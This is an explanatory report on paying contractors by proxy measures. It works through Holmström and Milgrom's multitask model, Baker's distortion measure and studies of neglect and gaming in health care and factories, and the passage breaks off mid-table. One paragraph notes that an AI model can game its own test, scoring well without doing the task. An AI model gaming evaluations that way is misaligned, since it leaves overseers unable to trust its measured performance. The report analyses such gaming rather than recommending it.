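# Paying for measured performance: gaming and neglected goals among contractors and AI developers

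## What does it mean to pay for performance by a proxy?

Under pay for performance, the amount a person or firm receives depends on a measured result. Sales commissions work this way, as do bonuses in many government contracts. Often the buyer measures something other than what it wants. For example, a school authority that wants educated children might reward test scores, and a bank that wants loyal customers might reward staff for opening accounts. The measure is then a proxy, which stands in for a goal that the buyer cannot observe or cannot write into a contract. Proxies are hard to avoid, and many work well enough. But the paid party may stop working on whatever the measure leaves out, or may raise the measure without serving the goal.

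Economists call the party that pays for work the principal and the party that does it the agent. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives the examples of an employee working for a manager, a lawyer with a client, a doctor with a patient and a chief executive answering to a board. In this report, the principal is mostly a government buyer, and the agent is always a firm or a person, such as a contractor or a company that develops AI models.

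### What the buyer can see and what it can prove

In the standard model that Holmström sets out, the agent chooses an effort *e* that the principal cannot observe. The principal sees only a result *x* = *e* + ε, where ε is everything outside the agent's control, such as the state of the market or measurement error. The contract sets the pay *s*(*x*) for each result, and the principal keeps *x* − *s*(*x*). If *s*(*x*) is a flat fee, the agent has no financial reason to do more than he would have done anyway. If it rises with *x*, he has a financial reason to work harder, but his income also depends on luck. An agent who dislikes risk will want higher average pay before he signs, so the principal covers the cost of that risk.

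In this simple model, *x* is the payoff itself, so a principal who sees a high *x* has what she wanted, even if luck produced it. With a proxy, there is also a gap between the measure and what she values. A longer record will average out the luck, but it won't capture the parts of the goal that the measure omits.

Buyers cannot always pay for the goal directly. Sometimes nobody can see whether the agent reached it. In other cases the buyer can see this but cannot base payment on it, because a contract needs facts that an outsider can check. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* distinguishes cases where one party's actions are unobservable from cases where the actions and circumstances cannot be described and verified to a third party such as a court. Much of what buyers care about is not verifiable, meaning that a court or an auditor could not establish it.

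Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that signs a long-term contract with the coal mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain so many impurities that it is hard to define "pure" in advance. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. Both sides can see what the contract left out, but the plant's manager has no clause to invoke. Hart is mainly interested in ownership, since the plant might do better to buy the mine. A buyer that keeps using a contract will usually look for something it can count and pay for that.

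### A city and its lifts

Suppose a city hires a firm to maintain the lifts in its housing blocks and wants them to be both running and safe. A meter on each motor records the running hours, so these are easy to verify. Safety is much harder to verify. An auditor can confirm that a technician signed an inspection sheet, but can hardly confirm that he checked the brake properly, and a badly maintained lift may run for years without an accident. So the city pays the firm $2 for each hour a lift runs. It pays the same rate for hours of planned maintenance, because otherwise the firm would lose money whenever it stopped a lift to service it. The firm's own log records why a lift was stopped.

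Each lift is scheduled to run 600 hours a month. In an ordinary month it is broken down for 30 hours and stopped for inspection for 10, so it runs for 560 hours, but the city pays for 570.

If the firm skips the inspections, the lift runs for those 10 hours, the city still pays for 570, and the firm saves the technician's wages. Every figure it reports is true. This is neglect, which means putting less effort into a goal the principal values because the reward does not depend on it.

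Or the firm can keep inspecting and log 20 of the 30 breakdown hours as planned maintenance. The city then pays for 590 hours, though the tenants have had no more use of the lift than before. This is gaming, which means raising the measure through actions that do little or nothing for the goal.

| One lift, one month | Ordinary month | Inspections skipped | Breakdowns relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
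| Hours running | 560 | 570 | 560 |
| Hours of real inspection | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hours broken down | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hours logged as planned maintenance | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Hours the city pays for | 570 | 570 | 590 |
| Payment | $1,140 | $1,140 | $1,180 |

A firm can game a measure without falsifying any records. Suppose a door jams on the fourth floor and the firm sets the lift to skip that floor. The motor still turns and the meter still counts, but the fourth-floor tenants have to take the stairs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) recounts a real example that a voter raised with Tony Blair during the 2005 British election campaign. General practitioners in England had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, so in many cases the local health bodies would not book appointments further ahead than that, even for patients who wanted one the following week.

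A city that treats neglect and gaming as the same problem could easily choose the wrong remedy. Suppose it fits a sensor that distinguishes breakdowns from service visits. The relabelling stops, but the firm still skips inspections, because skipping them never involved misreporting and the firm still earns nothing for safety. In Holmström's multitask model, an agent can neglect one task even when the principal measures the other perfectly. To get the inspections done, the city has to pay for some measure of safety, however rough, or pay less for running hours, so that a technician who spends a morning on inspections gives up less income from repairs.

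A good score also reflects a real gain when the firm skips inspections, but not when it doctors the log. Skipping inspections adds 10 running hours, which the city has to weigh against the added risk.

Holmström gives a real example of each. The plain case of gaming is the American bank Wells Fargo, where branch managers under tightening sales goals opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The accounts raised measured performance and earned bonuses, but brought the bank only about $2.6 million. It later paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks the damage to its reputation cost far more. His example of neglect is BP, whose exploration arm pushed hard for measurable results before the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, at the expense of safety work that is difficult to monitor. This case is less certain, because Holmström says the spill has been explained in many ways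 and calls the pressure for results only a likely cause.

### Other people's words for the same things

Writers on public management make much the same distinction, though not always with the same labels. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, call neglect "effort substitution" and use "gaming" to mean making measured performance look better than it is. They looked for both after the English National Health Service set a four-hour limit on patients' waits in hospital emergency departments. In data from all 155 hospital trusts, they found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of either problem. So a target can work, and people who assume it has done damage without checking may be wrong.

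Bevan and Hood, who studied targets in the same health service, use "gaming" more broadly to include letting performance slip where no target applies, which is neglect under the definitions above. The same skipped inspection would count as gaming in their paper and as effort substitution in Kelman and Friedman's.

Bevan and Hood raise a problem that any buyer faces when a contractor reports that it has met its target. The lifts may be running and safe, or they may be running at the expense of inspections. The firm may also be adding hours that help no tenant, or it may have missed the target and altered the log. The reported figure is the same in all four cases, so the city cannot use it to tell them apart unless it already knows how honest its contractors are.

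AI researchers also speak of a model gaming its own test when it finds a way to score well without doing the task. But the model is not an agent in the sense used here, because it signs no contract and receives no fee. The agent is the company that trained it, which may have a good deal to gain from the score. These definitions don't settle whether anyone actually rewards AI developers for passing safety evaluations (tests of whether a model is dangerous).

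### Kerr's folly and Goodhart's law

Steven Kerr, a management scholar, gave an early statement of the problem in a 1975 article for the *Academy of Management Journal*, which he updated twenty years later. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), begins with the observation that most organisms find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. This describes both gaming and neglected goals, though Kerr does not separate them.

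His examples mix them too. Society hopes that professors will teach well but rewards them for publications, so they neglect teaching for research. Universities hope that students will learn but reward grades, which leads to plagiarism and fraternity houses with files of old examination papers. An insurance company wanted surgical claims paid accurately but counted returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained loudly while overpaid ones often kept quiet, and new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" He also briefly mentions government purchasing, where a cost-plus contract, which repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, rewards spending, though the official who awards it presumably hopes for thrift.

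Kerr suggests four causes, two of which concern measurement. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards, and they notice visible work more readily than invisible work. But some people who hand out rewards never wanted the behaviour they claim to want, and others put morality or fairness ahead of efficiency. So when a government buyer gets a poor result from a proxy, it may have chosen the proxy badly, or it may have wanted something else from the start.

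The article is weak evidence because Kerr picked cases that fit his argument. The most striking comes from Broward County, Florida, where court-appointed experts examine elderly or disabled people whose competence is in question. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570 (about 95%) resulted in a verdict of incapacity. The higher fee may have contributed, but Kerr gives no figure for a county that paid the same fee for either finding, and perhaps few doubtful cases reach a hearing at all.

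Holmström complains that Kerr offers little on other ways of motivating people. Boettger and Greer (1994) go further in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that the practice need not be folly. They argue that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. The city might have such a reason if it trusts the technicians to look after the brakes out of professional pride. Kerr accepts that some people do good work without being rewarded for it, but says that in such cases the person who designed the rewards is "only a fortunate bystander".

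Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but the law also applies to the lifts. Before the city paid for running hours, long hours may well have been a fair sign of a safe lift, because good maintenance produced both. Once the city pays for hours, a firm can produce them without making the lift safe, so hours become a poor guide to safety. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people now use the name much more widely, for cases where someone pushes a metric so far that further gains are useless or harmful. In that loose sense the law covers both neglect and gaming, so the city cannot use it to tell which problem it has.

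### How the money depends on the score

Each additional hour in the lift firm's score raises its pay by $2, in good months and bad. Such a bonus has the form *s*(*x*) = α*x* + β, where *x* is the score, α is the rate ($2 an hour here) and β is a fixed fee (zero in the lift contract). Economists call α, the change in pay per unit of the measure, the power of the incentive.

With a threshold, hours are no longer all worth the same. Suppose the city pays a flat monthly bonus of $100 for each lift, but only if it reaches 580 paid hours. The 580th hour is then worth $100, and no other hour adds anything to the bonus. On the figures above, the honest firm misses the bonus at 570 hours, while the firm that relabels its breakdowns collects it at 590. With a cap, the bonus grows with the score up to a set level, and better performance beyond that earns nothing more.

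Procurement credit rewards a good rating or certificate with an advantage in a tender instead of a bonus. The advantage can be extra points or a notional price cut, where the buyer ranks the bid as though it were cheaper but still pays the full price. The city might award 5 points out of 100 in its next lift tender to any firm with a good record on running hours. Those points would win the contract for a firm that would otherwise lose by 3, but would make no difference to one that would win or lose by 10 anyway. A firm rarely knows beforehand how close the contest will be, so it may work hard for the rating, or cheat to get it.

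## Why does paying for one goal draw effort away from another?

When a city switches a lift firm from a flat fee to payment for each hour the lifts run, the firm may inspect brakes less, even though inspections earn nothing extra under either contract. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard explanation. People do some work without extra pay because they don't mind it or even enjoy it. Once one task earns money, time spent on anything else costs them what they could have earned, so they give up some of the work they used to do for nothing.

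Holmström and Milgrom start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing, and to drill the basic skills that standardised exams test. The critics wanted a fixed salary instead. A fixed salary is hard to justify in a model with a single task, where even a rough measure of performance usually makes some bonus worthwhile, but the critics can be right when there are two tasks.

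### Efforts, signals and pay

In the model, the agent divides his effort between several tasks. For two tasks, call the efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂. They cost him *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) in time and tiredness, and they bring the principal a benefit of *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂). She may be unable to verify the benefit and, as in the standard model, she sees only a noisy signal of each effort:

*x*₁ = *t*₁ + ε₁ and *x*₂ = *t*₂ + ε₂

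The errors ε₁ and ε₂ average zero and have variances σ₁² and σ₂². A precise measure has a small error variance. If nobody can measure a task at all, its error variance is infinite and its signal is useless.

Pay again follows a straight line, now with a separate rate for each task: *w* = α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + β. The agent dislikes risk to a degree *r*. His certainty equivalent is the sure sum of money that he would value as highly as the job, with its uncertain pay and its effort. If the two errors are unrelated, it is

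CE = α₁*t*₁ + α₂*t*₂ + β − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½*r*(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

This is his expected pay, minus the cost of his effort, minus a discount for risk. The principal doesn't mind risk, and expects to keep *B* minus the pay. Adding her share to his gives the total that the contract creates:

*B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½*r*(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

The pay cancels out of the total because he receives what she pays. The fixed fee β therefore only determines how they split the total. The rates α₁ and α₂ affect its size because he considers them when deciding how to spend his time. The best contract uses the pair of rates that makes the total as large as possible, given that he will choose the efforts that are best for him.

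The model assumes straight-line pay, which Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1987 to be the best form of contract if the agent can keep adjusting his effort as he watches his results build up. They think the model best fits piece rates and commissions over a month or a quarter, and admit that they apply it more widely.

The agent adds effort to a task until one more unit would cost him as much as it pays. If the tasks don't affect each other's cost, the best rate for task 1 is

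α₁ = *B*₁ / (1 + *rC*₁₁σ₁²)

Here *B*₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of effort on task 1, and *C*₁₁ is how quickly the task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it. The pay rate doesn't depend on task 2, and it is lower if the measure is noisy or the agent dislikes risk.

That changes when nobody can measure task 2 and the tasks do affect each other. As long as the agent still does some of both, the best rate becomes

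α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

The new term *C*₁₂ is the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the cost of a further unit on the other. If it is positive, the tasks compete, and if it is negative, doing one makes the other easier. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that the principal loses with each extra unit of measured effort. So the numerator is the value she gains on task 1 minus the value she loses on task 2. If the loss is bigger, the formula gives a negative rate, which means charging the agent for doing something she wants done. In practice he could often avoid the charge by lowering his measured performance at no cost to himself, and then the best rate is zero, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

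### A technician with two jobs

Suppose the city replaces the lift firm with a single technician. He divides his effort between repairs (*t*₁), which show up in the running hours, and inspections (*t*₂), which aren't measured. His pride in the work is worth $3 to him per unit of effort on either task. His cost of effort is ½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) + 0.5*t*₁*t*₂, where the last term makes the tasks compete, because doing more repairs makes inspections more tiring. The city values the result at *t*₁ + 4*t*₂, so a unit of inspection is worth four times as much to it as a unit of repair. The running hours measure his repair effort without noise.

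If the city pays a bonus of α for each unit of repairs, he stops adding effort to each task at the point where

3 + α = *t*₁ + 0.5*t*₂ and 3 = *t*₂ + 0.5*t*₁

The bonus, α, appears only in the equation for repairs, but in the equation for inspections he does half a unit less inspection for every extra unit of repairs. Together, the equations give repairs of *t*₁ = 2 + 4α/3 and inspections of *t*₂ = 2 − 2α/3, until inspections reach zero at a bonus of $3. The table also shows the results when the interaction term in his cost is zero or −0.5.

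| Interaction between tasks | Bonus per unit of repairs | Repairs (*t*₁) | Inspections (*t*₂) | Value to the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (they compete) | $0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| +0.5 | $2 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 7.33 |
| +0.5 | $3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 (unrelated) | $0 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 0 | $2 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| −0.5 (they help each other) | $0 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| −0.5 | $2 | 8.67 | 7.33 | 38 |

When the tasks compete, a bonus of $2 more than doubles repairs but lowers the value to the city from 10 to 7.33, even before subtracting the bonus itself. An official who looked only at the running hours would call the bonus a success. The formula also predicts the loss in value, because its top line is negative (1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1).

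When the interaction is minus 0.5, the same bonus raises both efforts. The technician might find it easier to check a brake when he is already in the motor room with his tools out. Because the work is easier for him in this case, he does more of it at every level of pay, so the bonus's effect is the difference between the two rows with the same interaction. Inspections rise from 6 to 7.33 although nobody pays for them. Leaving a task unrewarded therefore isn't enough to cause neglect, because the tasks must also compete for the agent's effort.

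A bonus can be worthwhile even if it causes some neglect. If the interaction term is 0.1, a small bonus draws some effort away from inspections, but the city gains more from the extra repairs than it loses. With these numbers, the loss exceeds the gain once the interaction term rises above 0.25.

### When a fixed wage beats every bonus

Holmström and Milgrom derive their starkest result for a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. Delays are common and can be very disruptive, and it would be easy to write a bonus for finishing on time into the contract, but homeowners rarely do. With *t*₁ now standing for attention to the deadline and *t*₂ for attention to everything that the homeowner can't measure, such as courtesy, detail and good advice, the conditions are:

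- The contractor's cost depends only on his total attention, *t*₁ + *t*₂, and rises ever more steeply. An hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other.
- He is content to work up to some total *T*, greater than zero, without extra pay.
- The homeowner has a measure of punctuality, perhaps a rough one, and none of the rest.
- She values both kinds of attention, but a job done with no care at all is worthless to her however punctual it is: *B*(*t*₁, 0) = 0.

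Under these conditions the best straight-line contract has a rate of zero. On a fixed wage, the contractor works for *T* hours and doesn't care how he divides them, so he is willing to follow whatever split the homeowner asks for. Any bonus for punctuality, even a cent, makes an hour spent on the deadline pay better than an hour spent on care, though both take the same effort. He then spends all his time on the deadline, and the job is worthless. A penalty for punctuality would make him ignore the deadline, which the homeowner could also get by asking for it under a fixed wage.

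The proof doesn't depend on the contractor's dislike of risk. In a model with one task, risk normally holds the bonus down. If the agent didn't mind risk, the principal could let him keep every dollar his work brought in and charge him a fixed sum in return, and he would work exactly as hard as the job warranted. But this requires her to measure what his work brings in. The homeowner can't measure *B*, so she can't let the contractor keep it. She can only pay for the deadline, which gives him a stake in one part of the job and none in the rest. Setting *r* to zero removes the discount for risk but doesn't solve this problem. The technician's case is similar, as neither *r* nor the noise appears in the top line of the formula. Holmström and Milgrom credit the economist George Baker with the point that an incentive problem can arise without risk aversion when the benefit is hard to observe.

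Risk can also lead to a fixed wage. If even the first minute of a task is unpleasant, the agent won't start it unless the bonus is large enough. A bonus that large puts some of his income at risk, and the principal must compensate him for that. If she wants only a little effort on the task, she may do better to offer no bonus for it.

The remodelling result depends on extreme conditions. Few people find a tenth hour on the same task as easy as switching to another, so a one-cent bonus would be very unlikely to eliminate all care in a real job. But a fixed wage still beats any bonus in the technician example, which doesn't require that condition or the condition that a job without inspections is worthless.

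The argument depends on unpaid motivation, though. If the technician takes no pride in either task, a fixed wage gets the city nothing, whereas a bonus of $2 gets it two units of repairs. This makes the result harder to apply to companies than to teachers, because companies don't enjoy their work. But a company may keep up its inspections for fear of lawsuits or of losing the next contract, and then much the same argument applies.

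Holmström and Milgrom point to several patterns in real contracts that fit the theory. Bonuses for timely completion are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and monitor its quality, but rare in home remodelling. Holmström and Milgrom concede that another plausible explanation for this rarity is that homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would void the old deadline.

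They apply the same reasoning to ownership. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who runs down the restaurant to boost this month's sales bears the loss, whereas a manager on a high commission would leave it to the company. The lift firm is like that manager, because the city owns the lifts and must replace them if they wear out early.

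All of this evidence is circumstantial, because the companies chose their own contracts and may have had other reasons for them. A direct test requires changing the pay and then looking at the work it doesn't reward.

### What happens when nobody checks the quality

Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran such a test in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012 (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2015). The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks or wedging components into clock modules. Each factory counted what every worker produced, but it sampled at most 5% of the goods for defects and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly examine all of the goods and count each worker's mistakes hour by hour. The workers therefore had every reason to think that nobody could see the quality of their individual work.

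After a period of normal work, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The rest received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round, usually the following day, the two groups swapped. The target was on average 24% above normal output, and the bonus came to about 40% of base pay.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Defects were rare, however, and the simple averages give a better idea of how much quality was lost. Workers made 1.2% of all the mistakes they could have made in the hours with the letter alone and 1.6% in the hours with the bonus, a rise of about a third that was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06). The 72.4% comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which also allows for differences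 between workers. About a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers first added a tiny number to every observation. They report that the size of this number does not affect their results. Output rose by more than enough to make up for the defects, so a factory would probably come out ahead unless a faulty clock or alarm cost it far more than a sound one earned.

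The results also differed widely between factories. In the three where workers normally earned a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. In the other two, where workers already earned a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects. The final version of the study (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018, *International Economic Review*) likewise reports a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat wages.

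The piece-rate workers may have been neglecting quality all along. In the technician's example, a bonus of $3 already reduces inspections to zero. Raising it to $5 increases repairs from 6 to 8 but can't reduce inspections any further, so a researcher who saw only the raise from $3 to $5 would find no neglect. Hong and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. The factories weren't randomly assigned to one kind of wage or the other, and the tasks differed between them, so the comparison can't settle the question.

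The secrecy of the inspections probably mattered a good deal. Most earlier studies found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues argue that this is because the workers in those studies knew their employer could see the quality of their work. An employer who sees shoddy work can respond later, even if the contract doesn't tie pay to quality. In an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, managers could observe the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did no detectable harm to quality.

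Chetty, Saez and Sandor's study of academic referees, which Hong and colleagues also describe, shows the difference within a single job. The *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit their reports before a deadline, and they got faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knows who they are, did not change, but their reports to the papers' authors, who see them anonymously, became slightly shorter.

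### Neglect over several years

The factory workers had the bonus for about a day. Professionals with settled habits might take longer to neglect unrewarded work, or might never do so. In 2004 the British National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied up to 25% of family doctors' income to 146 indicators, such as the share of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure was on record. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) tested whether the doctors then neglected care outside the scheme. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to compare 23 activities that the scheme rewarded with 19 that it didn't. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years up to spring 2003 and compared it with what the doctors later did.

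In the scheme's first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities rose above their earlier trends, while the unrewarded ones as a group stayed on trend. By the third year, 14 of the rewarded activities were still above trend, and the unrewarded ones as a group had fallen below it. Unrewarded measurements, such as blood tests, showed the clearest shortfall, at 5.6% below their earlier trend.

Care can improve and still fall below trend. For example, the scheme didn't reward cholesterol tests for patients with peripheral arterial disease. The share of these patients with a test on record rose from 30.7% in the last year of the trend to 53.7% four years later, but the trend would have brought it to 63.8%. So the evidence of neglect depends on whether the earlier rise would have continued, which Doran and colleagues couldn't check because every practice in the country entered the scheme at once.

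There is some reason to doubt this, because by the third year six of the rewarded activities had also fallen below their trends, and doctors can hardly have neglected those in order to do paid work. The trends may have been too steep to last. But the unrewarded activities did worse relative to their trends than the rewarded ones did. Among measurements, the rewarded ones had been improving faster before the scheme, so trends that were too steep should, if anything, have made the rewarded ones look worse. Modest neglect seems the more likely explanation, but the 5.6% is a rough estimate.

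In contrast, doctors did one unrewarded activity much more than the trend predicted. By the third year, the rate at which they recorded the weight or body mass index of patients with osteoarthritis was 11.6 percentage points above the trend. A practice that is used to weighing some patients may well start to weigh others, in which case these tasks help each other, as in the last rows of the technician's table. This is a guess, but it would be odd if all 19 activities competed equally with the paid ones.

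In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. For care that it never rewarded, they report a median change against trend of zero after one year and −1.9 percentage points after three. These figures come from a single paper with nine simple measurements and ten treatments, exactly the mix that Doran and colleagues studied, so they are almost certainly the same evidence, not independent confirmation.

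The review has more information on the rewarded care, where the median gain was 6.1 points after one year and 0.7 after three. If those medians are typical, the gain in rewarded care was smaller by the third year than the loss in unrewarded care, though the two figures cover different activities from different studies.

Ho and colleagues also examined what happened when the payments stopped. The health service dropped many of the indicators in 2014, and Scotland ended the payments in 2016. Three years after a reward ended, the recorded quality of the care it had covered was a median of 12.8 points below trend. For the 14 groups of indicators with data on both the start and the end of the reward, the loss after three years (3.9 points) was larger than the original gain (1.4). In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent's own motivation is constant, so taking away the bonus should restore the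 old effort. These results suggest that going back to a fixed wage may not do so. The payments may have reduced the doctors' willingness to do the work unpaid. Or the doctors may have carried on with the care but stopped recording it. According to the review, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

Rewards other than payment from the buyer can also draw effort away from neglected goals. In 2002 the agency that runs Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began publishing scores for some aspects of care in every nursing home so that families could compare them. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the homes then improved on the published aspects and got worse on the unpublished ones. Demand became sensitive to the scores, which gave the homes a reason to improve them. She found no evidence that the homes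 cut spending on staff or other inputs to quality, so they seem to have redirected their effort rather than reduced it, as the theory predicts.

In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu used inspection records from 5,434 homes. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of care, including those for which the agency publishes no score, and the policy of publishing scores began in six pilot states. Lu could therefore compare published with unpublished aspects, in states that had the policy and states that didn't yet. She found that nonprofit homes shifted their effort just as much as commercial ones, and that among nonprofits, those with a larger share of income from donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished aspects. Good intentions apparently don't do much to prevent neglect, at least when the agent depends on customers who read the scores.

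Lu warns against concluding that the homes got worse overall. Residents may be better off after the shift if the published aspects of care matter most to their health. This is the comparison in the top line of the formula, and nobody knows the values for nursing homes. Researchers also disagree about whether the scores changed the quality of care much, particularly where homes had few competitors.

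An agent can also neglect a task at times when nobody is measuring it. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a 2025 working paper on nursing homes, reports that several core areas of care improved strongly in response to a central inspection, but nearly all of these improvements disappeared as soon as it ended. This is weaker evidence of neglect than Lu's, because care may just have returned to its usual level. Neglect in the sense used here would mean that the homes saved up effort for the inspection and gave residents worse care than usual for the rest of the year.

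### Why some bonuses do no visible harm

Holmström and Milgrom used teachers as an example, but the experiments on teachers' pay that Hong and colleagues cite go against the prediction. Muralidharan and Sundararaman studied bonuses for teachers in India, and Kremer, Glewwe and Ilias did the same in Kenya. In both countries, pupils did better on the measures that earned teachers money and no worse on the others. The English emergency departments that Kelman and Friedman studied also cut waiting times and, as far as the data could show, didn't neglect other work.

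This may be because progress in one subject helps with another, even if the two compete for teaching time. A child who learns to read better will probably do better in science too, so an hour moved from science to reading isn't entirely lost to science. Teachers may also have been doing so little unrewarded work before the bonus that they had hardly any to give up, like the technician whose inspections were already at zero. That would be much less encouraging, because the pupils would be missing the same things with or without the bonus.

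In other cases the bonus may be too small to shift effort noticeably. Each extra dollar takes two-thirds of a unit from the technician's inspections, so the effect of a ten-cent bonus would hardly show up in any data. Hong and colleagues mention a study of American health insurance plans in which performance pay had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of care. This isn't evidence against the theory, because a payment that draws no effort towards the measured goal takes none from other goals.

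Paying for one goal can affect people differently, even under the same scheme. When Fryer and Holden paid pupils for good academic work, the low achievers did worse on what the scheme didn't pay for, but the high achievers didn't.

With so many explanations available, the theory can fit almost any result after the fact. A researcher can explain neglect by saying that the tasks competed, and its absence by saying that they helped each other or that somebody was watching. To test the theory, a researcher would have to measure how much the tasks compete before anyone introduces the bonus. None of these studies did that, although the factory experiment came close by choosing work in which haste was likely to cause mistakes that nobody could trace.

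A buyer is in a somewhat better position than the researcher, because it can often find out in advance who does what. If the lift firm's technicians do both repairs and inspections, time spent on repairs is unavailable for inspections, and the city should expect a bonus for running hours to result in fewer inspections. If the firm has a separate inspection crew, the bonus should draw less effort away from inspections, unless the firm can move people between crews.

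## When does an agent raise the score without serving the goal?

A separate inspection crew would protect the city's lift inspections, but it wouldn't stop the firm from logging breakdowns as planned maintenance. The firm does this because it raises the score on which its pay depends. Competition between tasks can't explain the relabelling, since it takes hardly any time from other work.

Holmström and Milgrom credit Baker with the idea that incentives can go wrong even if the agent doesn't mind risk, which he set out in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) returns to the problem with a model of several tasks, which can be used to calculate the loss from a poor measure.

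### How the measure divides the agent's effort

Suppose the agent puts efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂ into two actions. Together they bring the principal a value of *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ and raise the score by *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. So *f*₁ is what a unit of the first action is worth to her, and *g*₁ is what it adds to the score. The agent would need ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²) in pay to make up for the effort. Effort on one action doesn't make the other harder, and the agent does neither without a bonus.

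If the bonus is α per unit of the measure, the efforts that pay him best are:

*a*₁ = α*g*₁ and *a*₂ = α*g*₂

A higher rate makes the agent do more of both actions in the same proportion. The principal therefore can't use the rate to change the mix, which depends only on the measure.

Write *f*·*g* for *f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂, and *g*·*g* for *g*₁² + *g*₂². The surplus is the value to the principal minus the agent's cost of effort, as the pay itself again cancels out. With the efforts above, it comes to α(*f*·*g*) − ½α²(*g*·*g*), which is largest when

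α = *f*·*g* / *g*·*g*

At this rate the surplus is ½(*f*·*g*)² / (*g*·*g*). If the principal could pay for the value itself, the agent would choose *a*₁ = *f*₁ and *a*₂ = *f*₂, and the surplus would be ½(*f*·*f*). Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the possible surplus that the contract obtains:

(*f*·*g*)² / ((*f*·*f*)(*g*·*g*)) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between *f* and *g*, drawn as two arrows from the same point. It measures distortion, the mismatch between what raises the score and what raises the value. The contract obtains everything if the arrows point the same way, 75% at an angle of 30 degrees, half at 45 degrees, and nothing at 90 degrees, so the best bonus at 90 degrees is zero. The length of *g* makes no difference. If the city counted minutes instead of hours, each *g* would be 60 times as large and the best rate 60 times as small, and the firm would behave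 as before.

Baker's second parameter is risk. If the agent dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, the surplus has to be discounted for risk, which lowers the best rate to *f*·*g* / (*g*·*g* + *r*σ²). A measure may do well on one parameter and badly on the other. A count of serious lift accidents over ten years would reflect much of what the city cares about, but most of the variation between firms would be due to luck. Running hours can be measured precisely, but they are poorly aligned with what the city wants.

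### Two measures that lose the same share

The lift contract can go wrong in two ways that look the same in the formula. In the first, the score leaves out something the city wants. Suppose a unit of repairs is worth 3 to the city and a unit of inspections is worth 4, but only repairs raise the running hours. Then *f* = (3, 4) and *g* = (3, 0), and the best rate is 9/9 = 1.

In the second case, the score includes something worthless. The city now wants only repairs, but relabelling breakdowns also adds paid hours, and adds more per unit of effort than repairs do. Then *f* = (3, 0) and *g* = (3, 4), and the best rate is 9/25 = 0.36. The last column of the table shows what happens if the city overlooks the relabelling and pays a rate of 1.

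| | Inspections unmeasured | Relabelling raises the score | Relabelling, at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
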